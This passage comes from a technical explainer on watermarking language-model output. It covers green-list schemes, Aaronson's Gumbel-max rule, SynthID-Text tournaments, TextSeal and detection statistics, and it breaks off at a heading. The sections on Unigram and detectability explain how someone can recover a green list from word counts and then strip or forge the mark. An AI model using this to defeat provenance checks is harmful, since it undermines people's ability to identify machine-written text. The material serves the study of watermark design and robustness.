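Raising δ from 1 to 2 seems worthwhile for texts of this length, but raising it from 2 to 5 catches only another 1.2% of texts and increases perplexity by almost half. Perplexity is a crude measure of quality, since dull and repetitive text scores well on it and a single wrong digit barely changes the average. The third column is the more worrying one for a provider whose users ask for facts or code.

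The danger depends partly on whether the software applies top-p before or after the boost. If it applies top-p first, with p = 0.95, a token at 99% is the only one left, and no value of δ can displace it. Trimming first doesn't help when the probabilities are closer, such as 70% for a correct answer and 30% for a wrong one. With δ = 2, a split that favours only the wrong answer lowers the correct one to 24%.

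Since the detector doesn't use δ, a provider can also change the boost without changing the detector. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using different values for prose and code, or turning the mark on only in certain contexts. A lower δ for code avoids some errors, but because code has little entropy, the mark may then be too weak to detect.

### How many tokens to make green

A shorter green list usually makes a stronger mark. When all tokens are equally likely before the bias is added, δ = 2 raises the share of green tokens to 88% if the list holds half the vocabulary (γ = 0.5) and to 71% if it holds a quarter (γ = 0.25). The 71% is better evidence of a watermark because unmarked text would have only 25% green tokens, compared with 50% for the longer list. Over 200 such choices, the expected z is 10.8 for γ = 0.5, 15.1 for γ = 0.25 and 16.5 for γ = 0.1.

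A short green list more often leaves the model without a good green word. If ten words would fit equally well, the chance that none of them is green is 0.1% with γ = 0.5, 6% with γ = 0.25 and 35% with γ = 0.1. In those cases the boost can only favour words that fit badly, and the text gets longer without gaining a green word.

The choice of γ seems to matter much less than that of δ. In the experiments with δ = 2, lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.25 raised detection from 98.4% to 99.4% and perplexity from 6.2 to 6.6. With δ = 1, the same change reduced detection from 76.7% to 72.9%, though with about 500 texts per setting that difference could be chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found the best balance of watermark strength and perplexity at γ = 0.1, but chose γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 in their follow-up work.

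### How many preceding tokens to hash

The context width, $h$, is the number of preceding tokens that go into the hash. The first experiments used a width of one, so a given key produces one green list for each preceding token. After "the", for example, the model favours the same tokens in every response to every user.

This has two drawbacks. The text becomes less varied, because the model keeps favouring the same pairs of words. The watermark also becomes easier to uncover, because someone who collects enough output can count which words follow "the" unusually often and work out much of the green list for "the" without the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that finding every list by brute force takes about $|V|^{1+h}$ tokens, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $h$ is the width. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion for a width of one and 125 trillion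 for a width of two. An attacker who only wants the lists for common words needs far fewer tokens.

A wide context makes the watermark more fragile because changing one token changes the green list at each of the next $h$ positions. A few edits can therefore disrupt the watermark throughout a sentence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended a width of two or three as a compromise. They also suggested keeping several keys and picking one at random for each response, which makes the pattern harder for an observer to see. The detector then has to test every key and correct for the higher chance of a false match.

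A different hash can ease the trade-off between robustness to edits and variety in the text. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) hashed each of the preceding tokens separately and used only the smallest result. With a width of four, removing one token changes the green list only a quarter of the time. But nearby positions often share the same smallest value, which makes the text less varied. To compensate, they included the candidate token in the hash, so that each candidate has its own test for being green. With a width of four, this version produced text as varied as the original scheme did with a width of one, and the watermark was more robust to paraphrasing by a language model. Testing every candidate is slow, so they tested only the 40 with the highest logits.

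Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) add in *AutoMark* that very short contexts can also hurt detection, because they repeat often and a well-designed detector discards the repeats. The researchers used AI agents to look for better watermark designs, and one of the agents' ideas was to vary the context width. The software uses one preceding token the first time that context appears, and lengthens the context whenever it would otherwise repeat. According to Gloaguen and colleagues, this keeps the robustness of short contexts without the loss in detection. The agents were working on newer kinds of watermark, but a green list could use the same method.

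### A single green list for everything

In *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) proposed a design called Unigram, which uses the key to split the vocabulary only once, so the same tokens are green at every position in every response. The boost and the z-test are the same as in the original scheme. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) treats Unigram as that scheme with a context width of zero.

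Unigram withstands edits better because replacing a token can affect only that token, whereas with a width of one it can turn both that token and the next one red. Zhao and colleagues proved that their watermark is twice as robust to edits as the original, and they consider robustness the most important property of a watermark in practice.

Watermarking did not obviously reduce text quality. Zhao and colleagues proved that the divergence from the original model is at most δ²/8 nats per token for small δ, which is 0.5 at δ = 2. They also paid people to rate 100 watermarked and 100 unwatermarked texts from LLaMA-7B on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.665 and 3.660 respectively. With two ratings per text and a standard deviation of about 0.65, the test could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 points, but a large drop in quality is unlikely.

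Unigram's weakness is that its secret is simple enough to recover from word counts. At δ = 2, in open text, a green word appears about 1.76 times as often as it would without the mark, and a red word about 0.24 times as often. A word that would normally appear 100 times in a million tokens appears about 176 times if it is green and 24 times if it is red, so anyone who knows roughly how common the word is can tell which list it is on. A million tokens is only 5,000 responses of 200 tokens each. An attacker who has recovered the list can avoid green words to remove the mark, or favour them to forge it.

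Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could learn the list, but argued that a useful attack would be surprisingly difficult without access to the original model. That now looks too optimistic, because *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites later work in which an adversary reconstructed the list almost exactly. Zhao and colleagues also suggested changing the list occasionally. This limits what an attacker can do with an old list, but the provider must then test each text against every list it has used. With a new list each month, a text written at an unknown time in the past five years would need 60 tests.

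A fixed list can also cause human writing to be flagged as watermarked. The z-test assumes that a share γ of unmarked text is green, which is true on average over all keys but may be false for the key in use. Suppose that five very common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, together make up 20% of ordinary English. One key in 32 puts all five on the green list. Unmarked text is then about 60% green instead of 50%, and an essay of 1,000 tokens gets z = 6.3, which is above even the stricter threshold of 6 that Zhao and colleagues used.

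Their own tests did not show this problem. Essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, scored well below the threshold. But a test with a handful of keys can miss the unlucky ones. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* compared 100 keys on 10,000 unmarked samples and reports false positive rates vastly different from the expected ones. Hashing even one preceding token largely fixes the problem, because "the" is then green after some words and red after others. For a provider that may have to defend an accusation against a student, the risk of an unlucky key seems a stronger reason to avoid Unigram than the risk of a leaked list.

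### Why deployed systems took another route

The green list remains the standard starting point for research, but Google used its own method, SynthID-Text, for Gemini. SynthID-Text picks tokens through a kind of tournament, which Gloaguen and colleagues class as distortion-free, meaning that every token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. OpenAI's textGrain shifts probabilities, but in its first author's "warm" and "cold" example, the shifts also cancel out over the keys.

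With a green list, the rises and falls in a token's probability don't fully cancel. For example, if a token has a 99% probability, δ = 2 and half of the remaining 1% is green, the token falls to 95.9% when it is red but rises to only 99.4% when it is green, because it was already close to 100%. The average is 97.7%. In a thousand choices like this, the unmarked model would write about 10 unlikely tokens and the marked one about 23, however the provider draws its keys. Some of those would be harmless synonyms, and others would be wrong names or numbers. Unlike distortion-free designs, a green list lets the provider strengthen the mark by raising δ, but every increase adds more of these unlikely tokens.

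## Embedding a watermark by replacing the random numbers

A provider can avoid the green list's extra errors by leaving the logits unchanged and computing the random number for each draw from a secret key and the preceding tokens. Anyone with the key can later recompute the numbers and check whether the text fits them.

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist on leave at OpenAI, worked out a scheme of this kind in 2022. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson described it as a wrapper around the model that doesn't change the neural network. OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had already built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens of its output seemed to be enough to detect the watermark.

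### Aaronson's rule

Aaronson explained the rule on the podcast AXRP (2023). For each candidate token $i$, the software hashes the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate into a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives token $i$.

Suppose the model continues "The weather today was cold and…" with "grey" 50% of the time, "overcast" 30% and "damp" 20%, and the key produces these numbers:

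| Token | Probability $p$ | Keyed number $r$ | $r^{1/p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grey" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| "overcast" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| "damp" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.17 |

"Overcast" wins. Raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so an unlikely token needs a higher $r$ to win. To beat "overcast" here, "grey" would have needed an $r$ above 0.84 and "damp" one above 0.93.

Without the key, the numbers look uniformly random, and in that case each token wins with exactly its original probability. The proof is short. Let $Z_i = -\ln(r_i)/p_i$. The token with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$ is the one with the smallest $Z_i$. Since $r_i$ is uniform, the probability that $Z_i$ exceeds $z$ is $e^{-p_i z}$, and its density is $p_i e^{-p_i z}$. Token $i$ wins if all the other values are larger than its own, which has probability

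$$\int_0^\infty p_i e^{-p_i z}\prod_{j\neq i} e^{-p_j z}\,dz = p_i\int_0^\infty e^{-z}\,dz = p_i$$

The exponents combine to $-z$ because the probabilities add up to one. This procedure is equivalent to the Gumbel-max trick from statistics, so papers usually call it the Gumbel-max watermark.

A detector doesn't have the prompt, so it can't recover the model's probabilities. It can still compute $r$ for every token in a text and add up $-\ln(1-r)$ over all the tokens. "Overcast" contributes $-\ln(1-0.9)$, or 2.3. In unmarked text, $r$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average contribution is 1.

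In marked text, the average score depends on how uncertain the next token is. When $m$ tokens are equally likely, the sampler picks the one with the largest of $m$ random numbers, and its expected score is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. That is 1.5 for two tokens, 2.08 for four and 2.93 for ten. When only one token is possible, the score averages 1, as in unmarked text.

Over 200 choices between two equally likely words, watermarked text has an expected total score of 300. Unmarked text would score about 200, with a standard deviation of 14, so the difference is 7.1 standard deviations. A green list with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 reaches only 5.4 on the same choices, even though it distorts the probabilities and Aaronson's rule does not. Aaronson also proved that the text length needed to detect the watermark grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, so halving the entropy quadruples the required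 length.

The prototype hashed groups of five tokens, made up of the candidate and the four tokens before it (a context width of four). Aaronson advised making the group as long as possible but shorter than the typical distance between an editor's changes.

Aaronson's rule produces a strong watermark because the keyed numbers and the model's probabilities fully determine which token is chosen. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, measure a watermark's strength by the average divergence between the token probabilities with the keyed numbers known and the original ones. They prove that, for a distortion-free watermark, this equals the entropy of the original choice minus the average entropy that remains once the keyed numbers are known. With Aaronson's rule no entropy remains, so by this measure no distortion-free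 watermark can be stronger. However, this determinism also causes the scheme's main practical problem, a loss of variety.

### Tournament sampling

Google's SynthID-Text also replaces the random numbers, but it gives each candidate token a series of keyed zeros and ones instead of a single $r$. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, using a different set of zeros and ones for each layer.

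In a one-layer tournament, the software draws two tokens, which may be the same, and keeps the one with the higher value, breaking ties at random. Suppose "warm" and "cold" are equally likely, and the key assigns 1 to "warm" and 0 to "cold". "Cold" can win only if both draws are "cold", which happens a quarter of the time, so the probability of "warm" rises to 75% and that of "cold" falls to 25%. Another key could assign the opposite values and reverse these percentages. If both words have the same value, they stay at 50%. The four possible combinations of values are equally likely, so each word's probability still averages 50% across keys.

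For any number of tokens, He and colleagues write the result of one layer as

$$p'(w) = p(w)\,\bigl(1 + g(w) - G\bigr)$$

where $g(w)$ is the token's value, 0 or 1, and $G$ is the total probability of all tokens with value 1. Over all keys, $g(w)$ and $G$ both average one half, so the bracket averages 1 and the token keeps its original probability.

When a tournament has more than one layer, the winners from each layer are matched against each other in the next. A three-layer tournament starts with eight draws and has four matches in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers in their experiments. Running a tournament of that depth literally would take more than a billion draws for every token, but the software can instead apply the formula 30 times, feeding the probabilities from each layer into the next. The table follows the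 three weather words through three layers, using invented values.

| | "grey" | "overcast" | "damp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After layer 1 (values 0, 1, 1) | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| After layer 2 (values 1, 1, 0) | 32.5% | 58.5% | 9% |
| After layer 3 (values 0, 1, 0) | 13.5% | 82.8% | 3.7% |

The software draws the token from the last row. It will probably draw "overcast" because that token had a 1 in every layer, but it could still draw "grey".

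In the simplest version, the detector averages the values of all the tokens over all the layers:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $m$ the number of layers and $g_\ell(x_t)$ the value of token $x_t$ in layer $\ell$. Unmarked text scores about 0.5. With 200 tokens and 30 layers the score is an average of 6,000 coin tosses, so its standard deviation is only 0.0065, and a small excess of ones is significant.

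Each extra layer strengthens the watermark less than the one before. In a choice between "warm" and "cold", the chosen word has a 1 in the first layer 62.5% of the time. This falls to 60.9% in the second layer because the first has already used some of the entropy. By He and colleagues' measure, a single layer captures only 9% of the one bit available in this choice. As layers are added, the tournament approaches the same maximum strength as Aaronson's rule.

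Both methods slow generation only slightly. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, a 30-layer tournament added 0.57% to the time per token, and Aaronson's rule added 0.26%.

### The distorting setting

SynthID-Text can leave a stronger watermark if more than two tokens compete in each match. With three competitors in the one-layer example, "cold" wins only if all three draws are "cold", so the probability of "warm" rises to 87.5% instead of 75%.

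With three competitors instead of two, the watermark no longer preserves the original probabilities. Suppose a correct word has a probability of 90% and a wrong one has 10%. With two competitors, the correct word wins 99% of the time when only it has a 1, 81% when only the wrong word does, and 90% when they tie. Ties happen half the time and the other two cases a quarter each, so the average is 90%. With three competitors, the rates are 99.9%, 72.9% and 90%, and the average falls to 88.2%. The wrong word therefore appears 18% more often than it should, however the provider draws its keys.

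Dathathri and colleagues found that this distorting setting had substantially higher detection rates than a green list on 200-token texts, for the same rise in perplexity. A provider willing to accept some distortion would do better with a tournament than a green list. Google chose the two-competitor setting for Gemini after a live test showed no significant difference in users' ratings.

### What "distortion-free" promises

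Researchers have used "distortion-free" for several different guarantees. The weakest, which Dathathri and colleagues call single-token non-distortion, is only that each token keeps its original probability on average. Aaronson's rule and the two-competitor tournament both have this property. The guarantee does not extend to a whole response, because the keyed numbers repeat whenever the context does.

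Suppose a report uses the phrase "the outlook for the region is" twice, and each time the model is equally likely to continue with "good" or "poor". An unmarked model would choose two different words half the time. With Aaronson's rule and a context width of four, the hash gives the same numbers both times, so the model always repeats its first choice, even though each word still has a 50% chance in each place.

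Repeated context masking solves this problem. The software keeps a list of the contexts it has already watermarked in a response, and if one of them comes up again, it makes an ordinary random draw. Averaged over keys, every complete response is then as likely as it would be without the watermark. This is what "distortion-free" usually means for a single response, and SynthID-Text has this guarantee in Gemini.

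Contexts also repeat from one response to the next. If two people ask the same question, the software uses the same keyed numbers for both, and their answers will be more alike than two unmarked answers. To extend the guarantee to a set of $K$ responses, the software must store the contexts from earlier responses and skip the watermark when they recur. Common phrases would soon carry no watermark, and the software would have to search a growing list. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used $K = 1$, which preserves the guarantee for each response individually but makes repeated answers to the same prompt less varied.

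In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024) set a stricter standard. Nobody without the key should be able to distinguish the marked model from the original with any feasible amount of computation, even by sending many prompts and choosing each one after studying the earlier answers. They construct such a watermark from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers routinely assume that these functions exist, though nobody has proved it.

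*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) points out that any watermark that meets this standard is also distortion-free, but not every distortion-free watermark meets the standard. The paper classes Aaronson's scheme as detectable, along with green lists. A user can detect a basic version of Aaronson's scheme without any mathematics, by getting two identical long answers to the same prompt at a normal temperature. Aaronson's claim to AXRP that a user would have to break the cryptography to notice a difference is true only if the user never sees the same context twice.

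An undetectable scheme must prevent such repeats. It can begin each response with truly random draws until the opening is so unusual that no other response is likely to share it. It then hashes that opening with the key to produce the numbers for the rest of the text. Christ and colleagues therefore guarantee detection only for responses that used enough randomness. If the opening needs 100 bits of entropy and the text averages one bit per token, the first 100 tokens carry no watermark. Aligned models often begin in predictable ways, so they would need more tokens, and many chat replies would end before the watermark started.

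### The same question, the same answer

With one fixed key, Aaronson's rule gives the same response every time it receives the same prompt. A button for regenerating an answer would therefore do nothing, and best-of-n sampling would fail because the four candidates would be identical. For a chatbot, this lack of variety matters more than whether an expert could detect the mark. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) designed *TextSeal*, a watermark from Meta, to fix this weakness.

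With a fixed key, a user who gets a bad answer also can't get a better one by repeating the prompt. Suppose a model answers a certain prompt harmfully 1% of the time. With Aaronson's rule, 1% of keys would make it answer that prompt harmfully every time, and the other 99% would never do so. The overall rate across many prompts stays about the same.

The rule can also trap a model in a loop. When a response returns to an earlier context and the probabilities are similar, the software picks the same token as before. That token recreates the next context, so the software repeats the next token too, and so on.

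Sander and colleagues saw the effect when a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 5,000 mathematics problems. After they discarded wrong, incomplete or repetitive solutions, 48.0% remained without a watermark but only 39.8% with Aaronson's rule, a drop they attribute to repetition loops. With SynthID-Text, 48.2% remained, since a ten-layer tournament leaves some choices to chance. The researchers left repeated context masking out of their main tests because contexts of three or more tokens rarely repeat, but their results suggest that masking is worth including for long chains of reasoning.

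### Putting some randomness back

To restore variety, Aaronson suggested mixing in ordinary sampling, so that true randomness decides some of the tokens. This weakens the watermark, since those tokens carry no evidence of it.

Redrawing the token whenever the winning $r$ is low gives up the watermark only where it contributes little, but Sander and colleagues show that this distorts the probabilities. Likely tokens can win with a low $r$, so the software redraws them more often. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% and the software redraws whenever $r$ is below 0.5, the probabilities become 85.8% and 14.2%. Redrawing when $r$ is below $0.5^p$ instead, where $p$ is the token's probability, makes every token equally likely to be redrawn and restores 90% and 10%.

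TextSeal uses two keys instead. At each step, the software chooses the second key with probability α (0.1 by default) and the first key otherwise, then applies Aaronson's rule with the chosen key. With either key, each token keeps its original probability on average.

The detector can't determine which key produced a token, so it computes the score under both and adds them, with weights of 1 − α and α. For a given length, this multiplies the gap between the scores of marked and unmarked text, measured in standard deviations, by $\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$, which is 0.91 at α = 0.1 and 0.71 at α = 0.5.

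The table converts these factors into the amount of text needed for the same confidence. The last column is the chance that two runs on the same prompt are still identical after ten choices between two equally likely words.

| Method | Text needed | Two runs still identical |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1 | 100% |
| Two keys, α = 0.1 | 1.22 times | 39% |
| Two keys, α = 0.5 | 2 times | 6% |
| One key, half the tokens unmarked at random | 4 times | 0.9% |
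| No watermark | – | 0.1% |

TextSeal's default setting has little downside but restores only part of the variety. At α = 0.5, the answers differ much sooner, though never as soon as they do without a watermark. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining loss of variety may affect best-of-n sampling and creative brainstorming.

In this calculation, two keys are no better than leaving some tokens unmarked, since turning the mark off for a random 29% of tokens gives the same two figures as α = 0.5. When Sander and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 prompts, the two-key method and the corrected form of redrawing gave the best combinations of variety and detectability, with little difference between them. They preferred two keys mainly because the method fits the way providers speed up their models.

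Two keys also help with repeated contexts. The software can use one key the first time a context appears and the other the second time, so it needs an unmarked draw only the third time.

It is still unclear whether TextSeal or SynthID-Text leaves the stronger mark for a given amount of variety. Sander and colleagues report that TextSeal is better throughout the range they tested, but Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text beat Aaronson's rule, on which TextSeal is built, especially at low temperatures. The two groups used different detectors. Dathathri's group trained one on marked and unmarked examples, while Sander's group used a plain statistical test for SynthID-Text, partly because they could not reproduce the trained detector's results. For TextSeal, Sander's group used a test that relies on a second language model to give more weight to high-entropy tokens.

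Much of TextSeal's lead probably comes from that weighting. In the mathematics experiment, the average odds against a chance match were about $10^{15}$ to one for Aaronson's rule, $10^{14}$ to one for SynthID-Text and $10^{33}$ to one for TextSeal with weighting. Using two keys can only weaken the mark of Aaronson's rule, so it can't explain the jump from $10^{15}$ to $10^{33}$. Length may explain some of it, since TextSeal's solutions were about 40% longer than those with Aaronson's rule.

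### When a small model drafts the text

Large models generate text slowly because they normally need a full pass through the network for every token. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the small model gives a drafted token probability $q$ and the large model gives it $p$, the software accepts the token with probability $p/q$, or always if $p$ is larger. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the large model gives a higher probability than the small one does.

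This procedure reproduces the large model's probabilities exactly. Suppose the large model gives "grey" 50%, "overcast" 30% and "damp" 20%, while the small model gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. The software always accepts "grey" and "overcast", but it accepts "damp" only 40% of the time and otherwise replaces it with "grey". "Damp" therefore ends up at 50% × 40% = 20%. The software accepts 70% of drafts overall and replaces the other 30% with "grey", which ends up at 20% + 30% = 50%.

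Watermarking is harder here because randomness now enters at three points: the draft, the decision to accept it and the replacement. Suppose both models use Aaronson's rule with the same keyed numbers. The rule selects one token for each model, and a draft is accepted only if the two tokens match. In the example, this happens 63% of the time. With three drafted tokens per pass, all like the one in the example, the average output per pass falls from 2.53 tokens to 2.28, including the one the large model supplies. The watermark keeps its full strength, but the service is about 10% slower.

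The software can instead watermark the draft and then accept or reject it with a truly random draw, using the original probabilities. The drafts keep their original distribution on average, so the acceptance rate returns to 70%. The mark is weaker, though, because no key can reproduce the accept-or-reject draw. A 2024 proof by Hu and Huang, cited by He and colleagues, shows that no method can guarantee both the full acceptance rate and the exact watermarked distribution for every pair of models.

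Dathathri and colleagues provide one version of SynthID-Text that preserves detectability but may generate text more slowly, and another that preserves the speed but may be harder to detect. They designed a trained detector to recover some of the detectability lost in the fast version. They tested the fast version with Gemma 7B as the large model and Gemma 2B drafting three tokens at a time, and the acceptance rate was very similar with and without the watermark.

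He and colleagues found a way around Hu and Huang's result by requiring only that the tokens depend on the key as strongly as possible, not that they follow one particular watermarked distribution. They therefore compute the accept-or-reject draw from the key as well. The keyed numbers then determine every step, which gives the watermark its maximum strength without lowering the acceptance rate. In their experiments, detection improved and generation was just as fast. But a response that depends entirely on keyed numbers is again the same on every run, so a provider using this method needs another source of variety.

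TextSeal uses its two keys here, one for drafted tokens that the large model accepts and the other for replacements. The acceptance rate determines how often each key applies, so the software no longer has to choose between them at random. The detector can estimate how often each key was used or weight both equally. Equal weighting works for any split but requires twice as much text as a single key.

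Sander and colleagues tested this on three sizes of Qwen, Alibaba's open model, using a form of speculative decoding in which extra parts of the large model do the drafting. The models accepted 29% to 46% of drafted tokens, and the watermark did not change these rates. Detection of 400-token answers was somewhat weaker than with ordinary generation. At these acceptance rates, each key accounts for a large share of the text, so a provider will probably need well over the 22% extra text implied by TextSeal's default setting.

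## Detecting the mark and reading the result

Green lists, Aaronson's rule and tournaments all make a text's tokens fit the key better than expected by chance, and a detector measures that fit. It needs the text, the key and the model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A basic detector doesn't run the language model, so it takes little compute. Sander and colleagues measured 0.007 milliseconds per token, or about 3 milliseconds for a text of 400 tokens.

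### From a text to a score

The detector does five things:

1. It splits the text into tokens exactly as the model would.
2. For each token, it hashes the key and the preceding tokens to recompute what the sampling software used there: a green list, a number $r$, or a set of zeros and ones. The first few tokens lack a full context, so it skips them.
3. It drops any token that it has already scored after the same context.
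4. It adds up the scores of the remaining tokens.
5. It compares the total with a threshold, which depends on the number of tokens scored and on the false positive rate the provider will accept.

In the earlier example of 200 choices between two equally likely words under Aaronson's rule, marked text scores 300 on average and unmarked text scores 200. Only 1% of unmarked texts of that length score above 234, and one in a million score above 275, so a marked text with an average score passes both thresholds. If half the tokens were forced, marked text would average 250, which passes the 1% threshold but not the one-in-a-million threshold.

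A total of 250 has a p-value of about 0.0005, meaning that about one unmarked text in 2,000 would score at least that high. The p-value is not the probability that the text is unmarked, which also depends on how common marked texts are.

The provider can calculate these thresholds without collecting any human writing. But the calculation is right only if the tokens of an unmarked text score like independent random numbers.

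### Why repeated phrases cause false alarms

The first studies of text watermarks checked false positive rates on about 500 unmarked texts, far too few to confirm a rate of one in 100,000. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, in several languages, with ten keys each. The z-test flagged far more passages than it should have. The error shrank as the context got wider, but reliable p-values would have needed a context width well above eight, and a context that wide makes a watermark fragile.

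Part of the error comes from the z-test's assumption that scores follow a normal curve. Take 16 tokens and a green list that holds a quarter of the vocabulary. Eleven green tokens give z = 4.04, which on a normal curve corresponds to about 3 false alarms in 100,000. The exact probability of eleven or more is

$$\sum_{k=11}^{16}\binom{16}{k}\,0.25^{k}\,0.75^{16-k} \approx 0.00029$$

or 29 in 100,000. For Aaronson's rule, the total for unmarked text follows a gamma distribution, which also has a heavier upper tail than the normal curve. At 200 tokens, a z-test meant to flag one unmarked text in a million would flag seven or eight.

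Using the exact distributions only narrowed the gap, because repeated phrases still counted as independent evidence. In a bulleted list, for example, the same line break and bullet recur on every line. Suppose that 100 of a text's 256 tokens are the same token after the same context, again with a quarter of the vocabulary green. One key in four makes that token green all 100 times, so the text has about 139 green tokens instead of the expected 64, and z is 10.8. One unmarked text in Fernandez and colleagues' data, a list-like entry on a genus of insects, had a p-value of $10^{-21}$.

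The detector can avoid this by skipping either every repeated context or only repeated pairs of context and token. Fernandez and colleagues preferred to skip repeated pairs because this keeps more of the text. It is also sound in theory, since the key gives different tokens separate values even when they follow the same context. With this rule and the exact distributions, the false positive rates matched the theory at every context width except zero, where they were still slightly too high. A width of zero means using the same green list throughout, as in Unigram, so the excess probably comes from unlucky keys again.

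Sander and colleagues repeated the check for TextSeal on a million Wikipedia passages and found no excess of false positives. But at a rate of one in a million, that many passages should produce only about one false positive, which is too few to test the rate, so a provider still has to rely on the theory for rates that low.

### Testing several keys or several passages

Each extra test increases the chance of wrongly flagging an unmarked text. If a detector tries $M$ keys, each with a false positive rate of $p$, the overall rate is $1-(1-p)^M$. A provider that has used 60 monthly keys and tests each at a 1% threshold would wrongly flag 45% of unmarked texts. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each test needs a false positive rate of about one in 6,000.

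The same arithmetic applies if a provider gives every user a different key to trace who generated a text. In a simulation by Fernandez and colleagues, with texts averaging 149 tokens and an overall false positive rate of one in a million, a green list identified the right user 69% of the time among 10 users and 55% among 10,000. According to 樊, OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found OpenAI's mark and does not trace the user.

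Documents that mix human and machine text also need several tests. A 400-token passage that scores 7 standard deviations above average on its own adds about 2.2 to the score of a 4,000-token document, because the other 3,600 tokens contribute only noise. Sander and colleagues therefore also score shorter windows of the text and raise the threshold to allow for the number of windows. In their experiment, a test of the whole document missed a 400-token marked passage once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. Testing windows still detected the passage in a 12,000-token document, with a p-value below 0.0001. When they split the 400 tokens into five fragments across an 8,000-token document, each fragment was too short for the windows to help.

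### How much text a detector needs

Dathathri and colleagues name length and entropy as the two main factors in detection. The table shows how they interact under Aaronson's rule when some tokens are even choices between two words, with one bit of entropy each, and the rest are forced. The last two columns give the number of tokens at which a marked text has a roughly even chance of passing a 1% threshold.

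| Share of open choices | Average entropy per token | Tokens needed, all scored | Tokens needed, only open choices scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 27 | 27 |
| 50% | 0.5 bits | 98 | 54 |
| 10% | 0.1 bits | 2,200 | 270 |

When the detector scores every token, a tenfold drop in entropy means it needs roughly a hundred times as much text to find the watermark. A date, a definition or a short Python function therefore carries little of the watermark, because it is short and leaves the model little choice of words. According to Google's developer guide *SynthID*, the watermark is less effective on factual responses because changing the words risks making them wrong.

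Fernandez and colleagues measured how entropy affects detection in practice. They generated answers with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and Aaronson's rule, scored about 150 tokens per answer, and set a false positive rate of one in 100,000. The detector caught 43% of the answers at temperature 0.8, 71% at 1.0 and 80% at 1.1. Raising the temperature to help the detector would serve users badly, however, because it also makes the model pick unlikely words more often.

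Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token. Detection rates measured on small open models may therefore be too optimistic for the best current models.

The amount of text needed for detection also depends on the watermark. textGrain limits how much the key can influence each token, so that some ordinary randomness remains. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied how quickly its detection fails as text becomes more predictable. In their standard case, if the chance that the model picks anything but the most likely token falls tenfold, textGrain needs about a hundred times as much text. Aaronson's rule needs only about ten times as much with the best possible detector. They traced the loss to the way textGrain ties tokens to the key, and constructed a toy watermark that keeps just as much randomness but remains detectable where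 textGrain is not.

### Giving more weight to open choices

The last column of the table assumes that the detector can identify the open choices. Forced tokens' scores have the same average in marked and unmarked text but vary at random, and leaving them out removes that noise. With 100 open choices and 300 forced ones, a marked text scores 2.5 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text if every token counts, and 5 if only the open choices count.

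*Invisible Entropy* (2025) describes SWEET, a scheme that favours green tokens only where the entropy exceeds a cut-off and scores only those positions during detection. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) leaves the sampling unchanged and gives higher-entropy tokens more weight when scoring the text. This weighting improved detection on two collections of programming tasks but made little difference on high-entropy text, where most tokens receive similar weights.

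To estimate the entropy, the detector has to run a language model over the text, and it usually has to do so without the original prompt. The estimate can be rough. In Sander and colleagues' tests, even a model about a thirtieth the size of the generator helped:

| How the detector weights tokens | Median p-value of marked text | Time per token | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 in 63,000 | 0.007 ms | None |
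| By entropy, 0.8-billion-parameter model | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.115 ms | 1.4 GB |
| By entropy, the original 27-billion-parameter model | 1 in 160 million | 0.213 ms | 50.1 GB |

Sander and colleagues recommend the small model. That seems right for routine checks, but a provider can easily run the large one on a single disputed text.

Weighting doesn't create false positives as long as the weights depend only on the text, not the key. In unmarked text, the weights are then independent of the scores, so the provider can find the right threshold for any set of weights, for example by simulating random scores many times.

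If the detector knows the exact probability $p$ that the model gave each token, the mathematically optimal per-token score for Aaronson's rule is $(1/p-1)\ln r$. A forced token has $p = 1$, so it adds nothing to the score. Fernandez and colleagues found that this score gives extremely small p-values on unedited text, but that any edit removes the advantage and can leave it worse than the ordinary score. The model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so an early change makes them wrong from that point on. The rougher entropy weights are therefore a better choice for text that may have been edited.

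### Lattimore's refined score

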